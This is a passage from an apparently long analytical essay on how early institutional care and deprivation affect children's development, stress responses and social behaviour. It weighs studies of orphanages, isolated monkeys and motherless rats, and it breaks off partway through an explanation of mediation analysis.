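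Stimulation raised conscientiousness by about two-thirds of a standard deviation but had almost no effect on agreeableness, which covers kindness and consideration for others. The questionnaire had only ten items for five traits, so it could have missed a modest change. But the lasting gains were mainly in thinking, mood and self-discipline, and the trial provides little evidence that conversation and play made people care more about one another.

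Early hunger may still be harmful even though the supplement produced no lasting benefits. The children were already stunted when the trial began, so some of the damage may have occurred earlier, perhaps during the first year of life (the period studied in Barbados) or before birth. Poor families may also have shared the formula or given the child less of other food. Even with stimulation, the stunted children's IQs stayed well below those of their neighbours. Poverty, genes or lasting harm from malnutrition could explain that gap.

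Extra play and conversation may have helped children whose original problem was hunger, just as physiotherapy helps people to walk again after a broken leg. The success of stimulation therefore does not show that a lack of stimulation caused the children's problems.

The trial was also too small to compare the four groups closely. Walker and colleagues calculated that, with about 48 people on each side at 31, they had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations. Comparing two single groups, each half that size, raises the difference they could detect by a factor of √2, to about 0.7. Testing for an interaction between food and stimulation is harder still:

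interaction = (both − food only) − (stimulation only − neither)

This estimate combines the chance errors of all four groups and is twice as uncertain as the original comparison. The researchers could therefore reliably detect only an interaction of about one standard deviation or more, and few treatments have effects that large.

The more basic limitation for the argument about values is that nearly all these children, in every group, had a mother at home. The trial varied food, conversation and play, but not whether a child had a consistent carer, so it cannot show what happens to a well-fed child whose carers keep changing. To study that, researchers needed institutions that fed children properly, such as the baby homes of St Petersburg.

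## What happens in institutions that fed children adequately

In some institutions, staff fed children properly and treated their illnesses, but the children had no lasting carer. These institutions fall under the second and third of Gunnar's three levels of deprivation, and they are the closest researchers have to a test of missing personal care without hunger. The London nurseries lacked little except stable relationships, but babies in the Zurich institutions got less than an hour of attention a day.

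### The London nurseries

The residential nurseries that Barbara Tizard studied come closest to depriving children of only a lasting carer. Simply Psychology's *Hodges and Tizard (1989)*, a summary of the last follow-up, describes 65 children who entered care before they were six months old. The nurseries had plenty of staff, toys and books. But managers discouraged nurses from getting close to any one child, and many nurses soon left. The average child had had about 24 carers by age two and about 50 by four and a half.

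At two, the nursery children were slightly behind in speech. By four and a half they had caught up, and even those still in the nurseries had average IQs. Frequent changes of carer therefore did little harm to intelligence where adults talked and played with the children, as Rutter's 1972 scheme would predict.

The children's relationships were less normal. At four and a half, 24 of the children were living with adoptive parents, 15 had gone back to a birth parent and 26 were still in the nurseries. Of those 26, eight had a favourite nurse, eight were withdrawn, and ten sought attention from almost anyone, including strangers. Staff said about 70% of the 26 did not care deeply about anybody. The staff were describing attachments rather than guilt or kindness, so the resemblance to Bowlby's affectionless children is only partial. The children also had few people to care deeply about, because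 their nurses kept leaving.

Jill Hodges and Tizard followed the children to the age of 16, when 39 took part. They compared those living in families against teenagers who had never been in care. Most adoptees had grown close to their adoptive parents. Those who had returned to their birth parents were less likely to be close to them. Both groups got on less well with other teenagers than the comparison group did. They were also less likely to have a special friend and looked more to adults for attention.

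Two or more years without a lasting carer had evidently not prevented most of the adoptees from forming close bonds later. *Adoption*, the Therapeutic Care Journal's summary of Tizard's book on the study, reports her conclusion that early experience affects later development, but not in the ways Bowlby described. She thought adoption worked best because birth families often had too many problems of their own, though adopters' choice of children may also have contributed.

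Children in care may also inherit difficulties from parents who could not look after them. A British thesis, *Does the type of care matter*, tried to allow for this by comparing 19 primary school children who had lived in institutions since before age one with 19 raised in foster families after a similar breakdown at home. The children in institutions were more inattentive and overactive, and more of them showed little preference for particular people. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, but the similar family backgrounds make inheritance a less likely explanation for the difference.

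### The Metera centre in Athens

Children at the Metera Babies Centre in Athens had adequate food and health care but much less company than the London children. *Children in Institutional Care*, by Van IJzendoorn, Palacios and colleagues, describes their daily routine. Newborns lay alone in small rooms, and one carer fed and cleaned up to seven of them. At about five months they joined a group of 12 children. Each group had 12 carers, but they worked 24-hour shifts, so each carer on duty looked after four to six children. On a normal day, the infants spent 17.5 hours in bed and 3.5 hours playing.

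Despite the adequate food, these children grew less well than children in families. One of six studies of attachment among children in institutions also took place at Metera. In the usual test, a carer briefly leaves the child and then returns, and researchers watch what the child does. Across the six studies, 73% of the children showed disorganised attachment, meaning they had no consistent way of seeking comfort from their favourite carer. The usual rate is about 15%, and the rate among children maltreated by their families is 51%. But not all six studies took place in institutions with adequate food, and van IJzendoorn and colleagues caution that the result may not mean the same thing in an institution as in a family. A toddler who sees a carer only on some days has had little chance to learn what that carer will do.

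Most children left Metera for adoptive or foster families by age three. Researchers compared 52 of the adoptees, when they were about 13, with 36 teenagers raised in their birth families. On average, the adoptees still did somewhat worse on cognitive tests and at school, although most were within the normal range. The adoptees were probably healthier than Metera's children as a whole, because the few children who stayed until age five included some with serious developmental or physical problems.

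### The Hong Kong orphanages

The best adult outcomes come from a study of women who had lived in Hong Kong orphanages. In the 1960s, 100 girls left these orphanages for adoptive families in the UK after an average stay of about 20 months. Staff had fed them adequately and looked after their health but had little time for each child.

In the British Chinese Adoption Study, 72 of these women answered questionnaires in their forties and early fifties. The researchers compared them with women of about the same age from a national British study, some of whom had also been adopted. The women from Hong Kong had about the same mental health and life satisfaction as the British women.

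This counts against the idea that a first year or two without a consistent carer inevitably does lasting harm. However, the researchers had to rely on old case files for the orphanage years and on the women's memories for much of their childhoods. A child who was delayed or overfriendly at four could have recovered long before the study. The 28 women who did not take part may have been less happy than the rest. A questionnaire about distress and satisfaction could also easily miss an unusual way of relating to other people.

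### The Swiss infant homes

The Swiss study is much larger, and its researchers examined the children while they were still in institutions. Between 1958 and 1961, the paediatrician Marie Meierhofer surveyed the infants in all 12 homes in the canton of Zurich. Most were there because their mothers were unmarried or because their parents were migrants who both had to work full time to keep their residence permits. They usually arrived within two weeks of birth. Staff feared spreading germs, so they touched the babies as little as possible and fed them on a rigid timetable (Lannen, Sand and colleagues, 2021, *Development and Health of Adults Formerly Placed in Infant Care Institutions*).

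In *Raised in conditions of psychosocial deprivation* (2024), Sand, Sticca and colleagues reanalysed the records of 332 of these children, who were 11 months old on average. They matched each one by age and sex with a child from a Zurich family. Carers in the homes had spent an average of just under an hour a day with each child, including feeding and washing.

| Developmental score (about 100 is normal for age) | Infant homes | Families |
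|---|---|---|
| Overall | 84.8 | 100.5 |
| Language | 65.2 | 101.5 |
| Social skills | 83.3 | 102.1 |
| Fine motor skills | 88.1 | 98.8 |
| Gross motor skills | 89.9 | 100.8 |

Language was the most delayed and movement the least, as one would expect if the babies mainly lacked conversation. Children who had stayed longer had lower scores for language and social skills, but not for movement. Those whose families visited at least once a week had better social skills.

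Children also did somewhat better in homes where carers spent more time with them. Sand and colleagues had only an average time for each home, so they could not tell whether individual children who received more attention did better. Homes that gave children more time may also have been better in other ways.

### How good the physical care was in Zurich

Meierhofer's team recorded frequent doctors' rounds, vaccinations, daily baths and strict feeding schedules in all 12 homes, and judged the food, hygiene and medical care to be adequate. This is better evidence than most studies of institutions have, because the researchers saw the homes for themselves. But the feeding schedules don't show how much the babies ate, and the recent papers give no figures for their diet.

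Lannen, Bombach and colleagues (2022), in *The LifeStories project*, describe the infants as physically well cared for but report delayed physical development. A lack of personal care could have caused this delay, as in psychosocial short stature. Alternatively, some babies may not have finished their bottles in the scheduled time, or may have absorbed less food because of infections. The records rule out anything like the conditions in Romania, but not mild undernourishment.

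Disability from before birth is also less of a concern than in Romania. Meierhofer left out children with diagnosed medical disorders, and the average birth weight was 3,286 grams in the homes and 3,334 grams in the families, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But a baby of normal weight can still have inherited a difficulty or been harmed by alcohol. A University of Zurich statement on the cohort therefore goes too far when it concludes from the equal birth weights and early admission that harmful influences before the children entered the homes can largely be ruled out. When Meierhofer saw 143 of the children again at 13 to 15, her team excluded 17 of them from further analysis because of suspected epilepsy or other neurological disorders, some of which may have begun before birth.

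### The Swiss children sixty years later

As teenagers, the Swiss children had more depression, trouble at school and repetitive movements than expected. Meierhofer never published these results, and at the time she had no data on the Zurich families' children as teenagers for comparison.

The next follow-up began in 2019. A second paper, *Effects of early institutionalization involving psychosocial deprivation on cognitive functioning* (Sand, Sticca and colleagues, 2024), reports test results for 88 people from the homes and about 150 from the comparison families, all by then in or near their sixties. The group from the homes scored 0.67 standard deviations lower overall. The gap was largest in working memory, at 0.78, and there was no clear difference in verbal comprehension. Language had been the weakest area in infancy, so the children seem to have largely made up that loss.

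The deficit was still present after 60 years, but the people from the homes did not have low scores. They averaged 9.9 on a test where the average for each age group is 10, while the comparison group averaged 11.1. The people from the homes therefore seem to have had roughly normal ability for their age, while the comparison group was above average.

Some of the gap may have arisen after infancy. The children had spent an average of 4.3 years in institutions, and those who had spent more than about two and a half years there did worse. The later years in institutions may have added to the harm, or children with difficulties may have stayed longer because their families could not cope with them.

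*Ripples across generations* (Lannen, Graf and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group also had worse physical and mental health, lower incomes, lower life satisfaction and more difficulty with attachment. They were about one and a half times as likely to have died. Fewer than a third of the original children took part in the assessment, but participants and non-participants had similar developmental scores as infants, so those who took part were probably not unusually impaired.

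These results are much worse than those from Hong Kong, even though both groups had adequate food. One likely reason is that the girls from Hong Kong moved to adoptive families, while many of the Swiss children moved repeatedly between institutions, foster families and their own parents. The two studies also addressed different questions, and the Swiss babies may have had less attention to begin with.

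### Changing the carers in St Petersburg

In St Petersburg, researchers changed the care that children received instead of comparing children who had grown up in different places. They assigned different programmes to three baby homes, but not at random.

| Baby home | Staff training in warm, responsive care | Smaller groups with fewer, steadier carers |
|---|---|---|
| Training and structural change | Yes | Yes |
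| Training only | Yes | No |
| Usual care | No | No |

Before such a reform, a child in a typical institution might meet 50 to 100 carers in the first 19 months, according to van IJzendoorn and colleagues. The structural changes roughly halved the size of each group and gave it two main carers. Staff grouped children of different ages together, with and without disabilities, and stopped moving them to a new group as they got older. *Case report* notes that the comparison controlled for food and medical care.

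In the home that made both changes, the average developmental quotient of children without disabilities rose from about 57 to about 92. These children also grew better, responded more to their carers and showed more organised attachment. Children with disabilities also improved. Training alone brought smaller improvements, and children in the usual-care home improved little. *Improving care quality and preventing maltreatment in institutional care* reports positive effects of the combined programme up to six years later.

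This is strong evidence that a large part of the delay came from how staff looked after the children, because hunger cannot explain an improvement that occurred without a change in food. The growth results are less clear, because a carer who knows a baby may feed it more patiently, so the children could have eaten more of the same food. With only three homes, the results might also reflect some other difference between them, such as a better director.

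The effect on growth appeared again in Kazakhstan, where two institutions made similar changes without altering food or medical care. *Case report* describes six babies who entered the reformed wards in their first year and stayed at least four months. Four of them gained 1.5 to 2 standard deviations in height relative to other children their age. Among 165 children who had lived there before the reforms, average height and weight had stayed well below normal at every age. But six babies are a very small sample, and two of them had begun to catch up before they entered the reformed wards.

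The training-only home shows that teaching staff to be warmer was not enough to produce the full benefit. The rest may have come from steadier carers or from smaller groups, in which each child probably received more conversation and play. No home had the structural changes without the training, so steadier carers might have helped on their own or only in combination with training. A fourth home with only the structural changes could have helped to answer that, and a fifth with small groups but changing staff could have shown whether children need particular people or just more of someone's time.

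### Whether the gravest problems require global deprivation

Woodhouse, Miah and Rutter concluded in their review that the most severe patterns, such as quasi-autism and lasting disinhibited behaviour, appear after global deprivation. The studies from Athens and Hong Kong did not find the combination of problems that ERA had found after long stays in Romanian institutions. On this view, growing up in an institution does not by itself produce these deprivation-specific patterns.

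Length of stay does not explain the contrast. ERA's long-stay adoptees had spent about 19 months in institutions on average, about as long as the girls from Hong Kong and slightly less than the children from Metera. Good adoptive homes do not explain it either, because the Romanian children had them too. Good homes may explain why the adoptees from Metera and Hong Kong did well in absolute terms, which would make the institutions look less harmful than they were.

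The samples were small, but not too small to reveal a problem as common as it was in Romania. About a fifth of ERA's long-stay adoptees met full criteria for quasi-autism. At that rate, there would have been ten or eleven cases among the 52 Metera adoptees, which researchers could hardly have overlooked. A much smaller increase would be easy to miss. If the true rate were 3%, a sample of 52 would have about a one in five chance of containing no cases at all:

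(1 − 0.03)<sup>52</sup> ≈ 0.21

Selection could also hide some cases, because adoption agencies in Athens and Hong Kong may have held back children who seemed severely delayed or behaved oddly. Few children stayed behind at Metera, so selection is unlikely to explain such a large difference between Metera and Romania. Its effect is harder to judge in Hong Kong, where the 100 girls were only some of the children in the orphanages and nobody assessed them for quasi-autism in childhood.

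The conclusion fits disinhibited behaviour less well. Ten of the 26 children still in the London nurseries at four and a half were overfriendly, although they had enough food, toys and conversation. Some parents still described their child as overfriendly at eight. This behaviour can therefore occur without global deprivation, and the most obvious explanation in London is a lack of lasting carers. Global deprivation might make it more persistent, since ERA's adoptees still showed it after two decades in families.

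The evidence that quasi-autism depends on global deprivation is stronger, but it doesn't show that hunger was the cause. Romanian institutions gave children less attention as well as less food, and the English and Romanian Adoptees (ERA) study found no substantial link between low weight and quasi-autism. Extreme isolation could cause quasi-autism even in a well-fed child.

The Swiss homes, which combined extreme isolation with adequate physical care, would be a good place to test this. Nobody looked for quasi-autism there because researchers did not describe it until the 1990s. Repetitive movements like the teenagers' are a feature of autism but are also common in deprived children who are not autistic. Lannen and colleagues report that the raw data from the teenage follow-up survive in full, including interviews with parents and teachers, so researchers could still check whether any of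 these children had other signs of autism.

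## Whether chronic stress explains the social effects

Infants in understaffed institutions often cried without anyone coming, and many were hungry or ill. Such prolonged stress can change how the body and brain respond to danger and to other people. If stress alone caused the children's social problems, any sufficiently stressful infancy could have had the same effect, and the problems would not be evidence that children need to learn something from a carer.

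### How stress could alter social behaviour

The body responds to danger in two main ways. Within seconds, the sympathetic nervous system raises heart rate and blood pressure. Over the next few minutes, a chain of hormones called the HPA axis takes effect. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, stimulates the pituitary gland, which stimulates the adrenal glands to release cortisol. Cortisol helps supply energy and restrains inflammation. It also slows its own production, so the response normally ends soon after the danger does.

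Chronic stress in infancy can make the body's stress response systems either overactive or underactive. Rats that were repeatedly separated from their mothers as pups overreact to stress as adults. Neglected children and children adopted from institutions more often have low morning cortisol and a weak response to stress, though some studies have found the opposite. McLaughlin, Sheridan and colleagues (2015), in *Causal effects of the early caregiving environment on development of stress response*, suggest that cortisol may at first stay high because nobody soothes the infant, then fall as the pituitary becomes less sensitive to the signal from the hypothalamus. Some monkeys deprived of their mothers follow this pattern, with high cortisol in the first year and low cortisol later in childhood.

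Chronic stress could affect social behaviour by making a child's stress response either stronger or weaker. A child who is easily alarmed might avoid people or lash out at them, while one whose body barely responds to stress might approach strangers without the unease that holds most children back, and might be less bothered by being told off. But because chronic stress could explain both fearfulness and fearlessness, the explanation is hard to test unless researchers can predict which children will show which.

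Stress could also affect the amygdala, which helps the brain detect danger and learn which cues signal it. Wade and colleagues report that the amygdala is usually more active in young people who live with violence or other threats, although one study of teenagers found a weak initial response to angry faces. A child who learned to expect danger everywhere might mistake a neutral expression for a hostile one.

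### A carer as protection from stress

An infant can do little about stress except cry for help. Young children produce less cortisol under stress when a supportive carer is present, and the mother's presence has a similar effect on young rats. Mason (1960), in *Socially mediated reduction in emotional responses of young rhesus monkeys*, found that company eased distress in young monkeys. A child without a carer is therefore likely to suffer more from the same illness, hunger or noise. Missing care may do harm through stress, in which case stress is not a rival explanation.

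Suppose that a carer lowers a child's stress by *a* units, that each unit of stress lowers the child's score on a test of social behaviour by *b* points, and that the carer adds *c* points in other ways, such as conversation and play. Then:

effect of having a carer = *ab* + *c*

If *a* is 2, *b* is 3 and *c* is 4, a carer raises the score by 10 points, 6 of them by reducing stress. A researcher who adjusted perfectly for stress would find an effect of only 4 points and underestimate the carer's total effect.

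The argument about values depends largely on *c*. If *c* were zero, infants would need protection from stress, and a carer would matter only because carers usually provide it, so anything else that kept infants calm would work as well. If *c* is large, they also need something that they learn or practise with other people. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to study infants who were calm but had no company, or who had company but were still stressed.

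### Stress responses in the Bucharest trial

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project gives the best evidence that a child's care affects later stress responses. McLaughlin's team tested 138 children at about age 13. Of these, 48 had been assigned to foster care, 43 had been assigned to care as usual, and 47 had never lived in an institution.

After sitting quietly for five minutes, the children did three tasks. In one, they received negative feedback from other children. In another, the Trier Social Stress Test, they prepared a speech, gave it and did arithmetic while being evaluated. The last task was frustrating but not social. The researchers measured cortisol in saliva, blood pressure and heart rate. They also used electrical recordings from the chest to estimate how strongly the sympathetic nervous system was driving the heart and how much the parasympathetic nervous system was slowing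 it.

The table compares the foster care group's responses with those of the other two groups. The cortisol results are for the whole session, and the other results are for the Trier test.

| Response | Compared with care as usual | Compared with children never in an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Cortisol | Stronger | Weaker |
| Diastolic blood pressure | Stronger in all three parts | Weaker in all three parts |
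| Sympathetic drive to the heart | Stronger during the speech and arithmetic | Weaker during the speech and arithmetic |
| Heart rate | Stronger during the speech | No clear difference |
| Systolic blood pressure | No clear difference | Weaker during the speech and arithmetic |

Foster care had therefore moved the children's responses towards normal, but not all the way. Because chance decided which children were offered foster care, this is good evidence that the offer caused the change. The individual results are less secure, because the researchers made 25 comparisons, using five measures of the heart and blood pressure in each of five tasks or parts of tasks. Chance alone would typically produce one or two significant differences among that many. They found six, but most were only just significant. The measures are also related, so false positives would tend to occur together.

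Children who entered foster care before 24 months had a stronger cortisol response than those who entered later. Children placed before 18 months also had a stronger calming influence on the heart during the Trier test, which the researchers connect with readiness to engage with people. They interpret these results as evidence of a sensitive period. But age at placement was not randomly assigned, and splitting the 48 children by age leaves two small groups.

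The experiment also doesn't show whether weak stress responses caused the children's social problems or could have resulted from them. Speaking in front of evaluators is stressful mainly for someone who cares what the evaluators think, so a child with less interest in other people's opinions might respond weakly. Foster care made a clear difference in the Trier test but not in the frustrating task, which fits this explanation. However, the frustrating task produced smaller responses in everyone, which would make any difference harder to detect.

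McLaughlin and colleagues accept that many kinds of adversity can alter the stress response, so a weak response also does not show what was missing from a child's early life.

### Brain responses to danger in adopted adolescents

If early stress had taught children from institutions to see danger everywhere, they should find it hard to tell a warning from a harmless signal. Rosenberg, Guassi Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *Previous institutionalization is associated with elevated functional connectivity between the nucleus accumbens*, studied this in 43 adolescents and young adults adopted from institutions and 47 raised by their birth families. Participants watched shapes on a screen while in a brain scanner. One shape came with an unpleasant metallic noise in some blocks of the task, and the other never did. Participants could stop the noise by pressing a button.

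The researchers expected the adoptees' brains to distinguish less between threat and safety. They measured how closely activity in the amygdala rose and fell with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward and motivation. This connection was stronger in the adoptees whether or not a shape was threatening, although the evidence was modest (*p* = 0.036). An exploratory analysis found the strongest connection in early adolescence, so the difference may fade with age. In an earlier study by the same group, children from institutions learned normally which signals meant danger.

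The result is also hard to interpret because the two groups differed in age, IQ and family income. The adoptees were two years older on average. The main analysis adjusted for age but not for IQ or family income. On the intelligence test, 37% of the adoptees scored 110 or more, compared with 68% of the others. Among families who reported their income, 72% of the adoptees' families earned more than $100,000 a year, compared with 53% of the others. Greater wealth would probably have made the adoptees look healthier, so it is unlikely to have caused the difference. Lower IQ could have contributed to it, but adjusting for IQ might remove part of the effect of living in an institution.

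Rosenberg and colleagues also cite studies of children from institutions in which the amygdala's responses to pictures of a parent and a stranger differed less than usual. This finding is closer to disinhibited behaviour than anything the noise task measured. Stress may have altered the amygdala, but the scans could also reflect the fact that children who met their parents only after months or years with changing carers have had less chance to learn that one adult is special.

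### Monkeys raised in isolation

Researchers can give animals good food and medical care while depriving them of company. The American psychologist Harry Harlow did this with rhesus monkeys from the late 1950s. A review, *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, distinguishes two of his methods. In total isolation, an infant could not see, hear, smell or touch another monkey. In partial isolation, it lived alone in a cage but could see, hear and smell others.

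| Total isolation from birth | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| 3 months | The monkeys were severely distressed and some refused to eat, but the survivors played normally within about a month |
| 6 months | They played little with normal monkeys of the same age, and developed only simple play with one another after several months |
| 12 months | They showed no such recovery, and the researchers stopped the test after ten weeks because normal monkeys were attacking them |

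Isolation harmed some abilities more than others. Strongin, Gluck and Frank (1977), in *Development of Social Behavior in an Adult Total Isolate Rhesus Monkey*, report that isolated monkeys learned about as well as other monkeys on all but complex tasks. Yet as adults they were withdrawn, abnormally aggressive and unable to mate normally. Neither hunger nor harm that impairs every ability equally can explain this pattern.

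Stress could still explain the social effects, because isolation is stressful even for an adult monkey that grew up with company. In *Depressive-like behavioral response of adult male rhesus monkeys during routine animal husbandry*, Hennessy, McCowan and colleagues (2014) watched 26 males after a move from outdoor groups to individual indoor cages. In the first week, 18 of them sat hunched as if depressed. The move indoors may have contributed, but the study shows how hard it is to remove company without adding stress.

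Living alone at the time of a test can also affect the result. *Social housing status impacts rhesus monkeys' affective responding in classic threat processing* found that adult monkeys living alone showed less emotion than monkeys housed with others, and were faster to take food from beside frightening objects. Many of Harlow's isolates still lived alone after the isolation period, so some of their odd behaviour may have come from their housing when they were tested rather than from their isolation in infancy.

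### Replacing part of what was missing

Other experiments gave motherless animals some part of what a mother or companions provide. The table shows what each can separate.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they could not separate |
|---|---|---|
| Rearing with other infants only | Whether the infant had a mother | Her protection, touch and example |
| Moving or stationary artificial mother | Whether the artificial mother moved | Movement itself from the chance to respond to it |
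| Younger companions after isolation | Company after isolation | Touch, play and relief from stress |
| Artificial stroking of rats | How much touch a pup received | Relief from stress and other effects of touch |

Rearing infant monkeys only with peers comes closest to life in an orphanage, where children have company but no mother. Brunelli, Blake and colleagues explain in *Effects of a Mechanical Response-Contingent Surrogate on the Development of Behaviors* that these monkeys cling to one another for long periods, which leaves them less time to explore and play. As juveniles, they interact less reciprocally than monkeys reared with mothers. The clinging looks like an attempt to get comfort from other frightened infants, which would fit the stress explanation. But it also deprives them of social practice, so stress and missing social experience again occur together.

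*Abnormality of anxious behaviors and functional connectivity* compared 14 monkeys raised with other infants but without mothers to 11 raised by their mothers. It reports abnormal anxiety and abnormal connections between the amygdala and the frontal lobe in the motherless group. The mother-raised infants had also lived in groups with an adult male, several adult females and other young, so the comparison reflects the loss of a whole social group as well as the loss of a mother.

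In the 1970s, the American psychologists William Mason and Gershon Berkson gave infant monkeys cloth-covered artificial mothers and varied only whether the mothers moved about the cage or stayed still. Monkeys with stationary mothers developed a habit of rocking back and forth, but those with moving mothers did not. Lack of movement was therefore enough to produce rocking in these monkeys. Rocking is also common among children in orphanages, where it too may have causes other than a longing for company.

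A moving artificial mother did not supply everything the monkeys needed. Anderson, McKenney and Mason (1977), in *Effects of maternal mobility, partner, and endocrine state on social responsiveness*, tested four- to five-year-old monkeys that had spent their first year with artificial mothers. Males raised with moving mothers generally held back from interaction at first. A moving device also gives an infant something to follow and respond to, so its benefits may not come from movement alone.

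### Recovery with younger monkeys

*Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) describes several attempts to help isolated monkeys, including one in which the researchers gave four monkeys heated cloth surrogates after six months of total isolation. The monkeys clung to the surrogates and soon did less rocking, huddling and self-clasping. When the researchers housed them in pairs two weeks later, they began to play, but clumsily. Six months later they had hardly improved.

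The researchers then tried living companions. They introduced four males that had spent six months in isolation to three-month-old females, which were young enough to cling rather than attack. The animals met for two hours a day, three days a week, at first in pairs and later in groups of four. The isolated males huddled in a corner, and the younger monkeys clung to them. The males were clinging back within a week and responding to play within two weeks. By the age of one year, they were hard to tell apart from their companions. *Monkey Psychiatrists*, another account of this work, reports that disturbed behaviour had nearly disappeared within six months.

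Monkeys that received only comfort made limited progress, while those that also had a partner to play with recovered almost completely. This suggests that *c* in the equation is greater than zero for monkeys, because relieving stress was not enough. The evidence is not conclusive, since each experiment had only four monkeys and a warm cloth may relieve less stress than an animal that clings back.

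Gradually introducing the isolated monkeys to the outside world also helped them less than giving them younger companions. If the shock of leaving isolation had caused most of their problems, a gradual introduction should have prevented more of them.

The recovery is also evidence against fixed damage, whether from stress or anything else. Novak and Harlow later reported that even monkeys isolated for a year could develop largely normal social behaviour with younger companions. Isolated monkeys had done poorly with companions of their own age partly because those companions attacked them.

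Recovery is harder in adulthood. Strongin and colleagues took an 11-year-old female animal that had spent her first nine months in total isolation and housed her with an infant for 20 weeks. Her social behaviour rose from under 1% of observed behaviour to about 17%, but she kept biting and slapping herself. When she then joined six other adult isolates, her social behaviour fell to zero for the first two weeks. This was a single animal that had lived alone for a decade, so researchers cannot tell whether the early isolation or the later years made recovery harder.

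The younger companions had no mothers either. The researchers had separated them at birth, raised them in a nursery for 30 days and then given them artificial mothers and two hours of company a day. They still developed fairly normally. Scientific American's *Social Deprivation in Monkeys* presents earlier evidence that relations with other young monkeys may matter even more than a mother's care. Young monkeys may therefore need something safe to cling to and someone to play with more than they need a mother.

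Social experience also seems to have allowed some of the isolated males' behaviour to develop without giving them a model to copy. Male monkeys usually wrestle, while females chase one another with little contact. The isolated males had female companions, yet by the end they mostly wrestled. They could not have learned this by copying the females, although they may have worked it out with one another.

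### Rats raised without mothers

Researchers can separate touch from the rest of a mother's care more cleanly in rats, with the tube-feeding method already described. Mother rats lick their pups often, and researchers can imitate this with a brush.

*Intergenerational effects of complete maternal deprivation and replacement stimulation on maternal behavior* describes an experiment that divided the pups of each litter among four groups on the third day of life. From day 4 to day 20, two groups lived without a mother, one receiving very little stroking and the other much more. The other two groups stayed with their mothers for comparison. When the females later had pups of their own, those raised without mothers licked and crouched over their pups less and retrieved stray pups less often. They spent more time digging, climbing and chasing their tails.

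Most of the differences were between rats that had received little stroking and rats raised by their mothers. Rats that had received more stroking were in between, and did not differ significantly from either group. Stroking therefore seems to have partly restored retrieving, licking and crouching, but the experiment cannot show how completely. In *Maternal and littermate deprivation disrupts maternal behavior and social-learning of food preference*, Melo, Lovic and colleagues also tested nest odour and rearing with other pups. They found that stroking, nest odour and rearing with other pups prevented deficits in maternal behaviour and social learning.

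The intergenerational study also provides evidence about stress. Rats raised without mothers were more active in an open field, a common test of emotional behaviour. This activity and early rearing were both related to how the rats treated their pups, but the effects were independent. If early deprivation worked mainly by making the rats anxious, adjusting for their emotional behaviour should have removed much of its effect. But the open-field test is a crude measure of emotion and could have missed some of the stress.

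Other results suggest that the harm is partly specific to dealing with other rats. *Complete maternal deprivation affects social, but not spatial, learning in adult rats* found that motherless females learned their way around as well as others but did worse on three social tasks. For example, they did not distinguish a young rat they had met before from a new one. Gonzalez and Fleming found that motherless rats had less activity in the medial preoptic area, a part of the brain important for maternal behaviour. The difference was greatest in those that had received little stroking. Stress could still be responsible if it harms some brain circuits more than others.

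If stroking a motherless rat with a brush improves the way she later treats her young, part of what a mother normally supplies is a physical sensation that requires neither a relationship nor teaching. The daughters of motherless rats nonetheless treated their own pups much as their mothers had treated them. Since chance differences in genes are unlikely to explain this, poor care in one generation probably affected care in the next.

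### Reading values into animal behaviour

Some of Harlow's isolated females became mothers, and most ignored or attacked their first infants. They seem to resemble the children Bowlby called affectionless. But some infants kept trying to cling, and some mothers eventually let them. From about the fourth month, these mothers punished their infants less than normal mothers did, and they looked after their later infants adequately. This could mean that they had come to care about their young, or only that they had got used to being touched. Their sexual behaviour remained abnormal.

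The rats' behaviour is open to similar doubts. A mother that leaves a stray pup while she digs or chases her tail may lack the urge to retrieve it, or she may be easily distracted, since rats raised without mothers have poor attention and impulse control. The experiments show that early company affects care for young, play and the recognition of others, which may be part of human concern for other people. But no one has observed the rats following a moral norm, so the experiments do not show how a child comes to believe that cruelty is wrong.

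Generalising from monkeys to children is uncertain. Strongin and colleagues note that even two closely related species, rhesus and pigtail macaques, behave differently after isolation, although isolated chimpanzees resemble isolated rhesus monkeys. The stress findings also differ, as responses were overreactive in deprived rats but mostly weak in the Bucharest children.

Harlow's experiments were also not a fully independent test of Bowlby's theory. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* reports that the two men became close colleagues. Bowlby cited Harlow's monkey research to support his own ideas about attachment, and Harlow tried to design his research to support Bowlby's theory.

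## Whether cognitive delay explains the social effects

Children who have left institutions often have trouble with language, attention and reasoning, and any of these can make a child seem uncaring. Suppose a girl goes on playing while a boy beside her cries. She may not mind that he is upset, or she may have failed to notice, misread his face, or not known what to say to him. If many of the children's social problems come from such difficulties with language, attention and reasoning, they reflect limited ability rather than a lack of concern for others.

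### Inability that looks like indifference

*Institutional Rearing and Deficits in Social Relatedness* (Tarullo and Gunnar, 2005) describes several ways that cognitive and sensory problems could lead to social difficulties. A child may struggle to work out what other people think and feel. Poor attention may keep the child from noticing that a stranger is uncomfortable, or the child may notice but be too impulsive to hold back. Children from institutions also often have difficulty processing touch, movement, sights and sounds, so some may not perceive social cues in the first place.

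Tarullo and Gunnar's team gave six- and seven-year-olds adopted from institutions a *false-belief test*. In the usual version, a doll puts her ball in a basket and leaves, and someone moves the ball to a box. The child must predict where the doll will look when she comes back. Most three-year-olds choose the box because the ball is there, but most four- and five-year-olds choose the basket because they understand that the doll can believe something false.

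Nearly half of the adoptees from institutions failed both trials. The institutional adoptees did worse than children raised by their birth parents, even after the researchers adjusted for verbal ability. Children adopted from foster care scored in between and did not differ significantly from either group.

The adoptees from institutions also did worse on tests of understanding emotions, but that difference disappeared after adjustment for verbal ability. The emotion tests were meant for preschoolers, so they may have been too easy to reveal a small difference. In another study that Tarullo and Gunnar describe, children from institutions recognised angry faces as well as other children did but had trouble recognising happy, sad and fearful ones, and a child who does not recognise sadness is unlikely to offer comfort.

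Even a false-belief test measures more than the understanding of other minds, because the child must also remember the story and resist pointing to where the ball really is. Tarullo and Gunnar therefore suggest that poor executive functions could explain both the children's friendliness to strangers and their low scores on such tests.

However, general ability does not explain every difference. At age four, the Romanian adoptees in ERA engaged in less pretend play than the UK adoptees, even after researchers controlled for cognitive and verbal ability. Children who had arrived before six months of age later had few lasting problems, but at four they pretended as little as those who had arrived between six and 24 months.

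### Dividing an effect between two paths

Researchers use *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of an effect passes through a mediator. Suppose that deprivation lowers a child's IQ by 12 points, and that each point of IQ is worth 0.5 points on an empathy scale. Suppose also that deprivation lowers empathy by a further 4 points directly, meaning by any path other than IQ. Then:

total loss of empathy = (12 × 0.5) + 4 = 10

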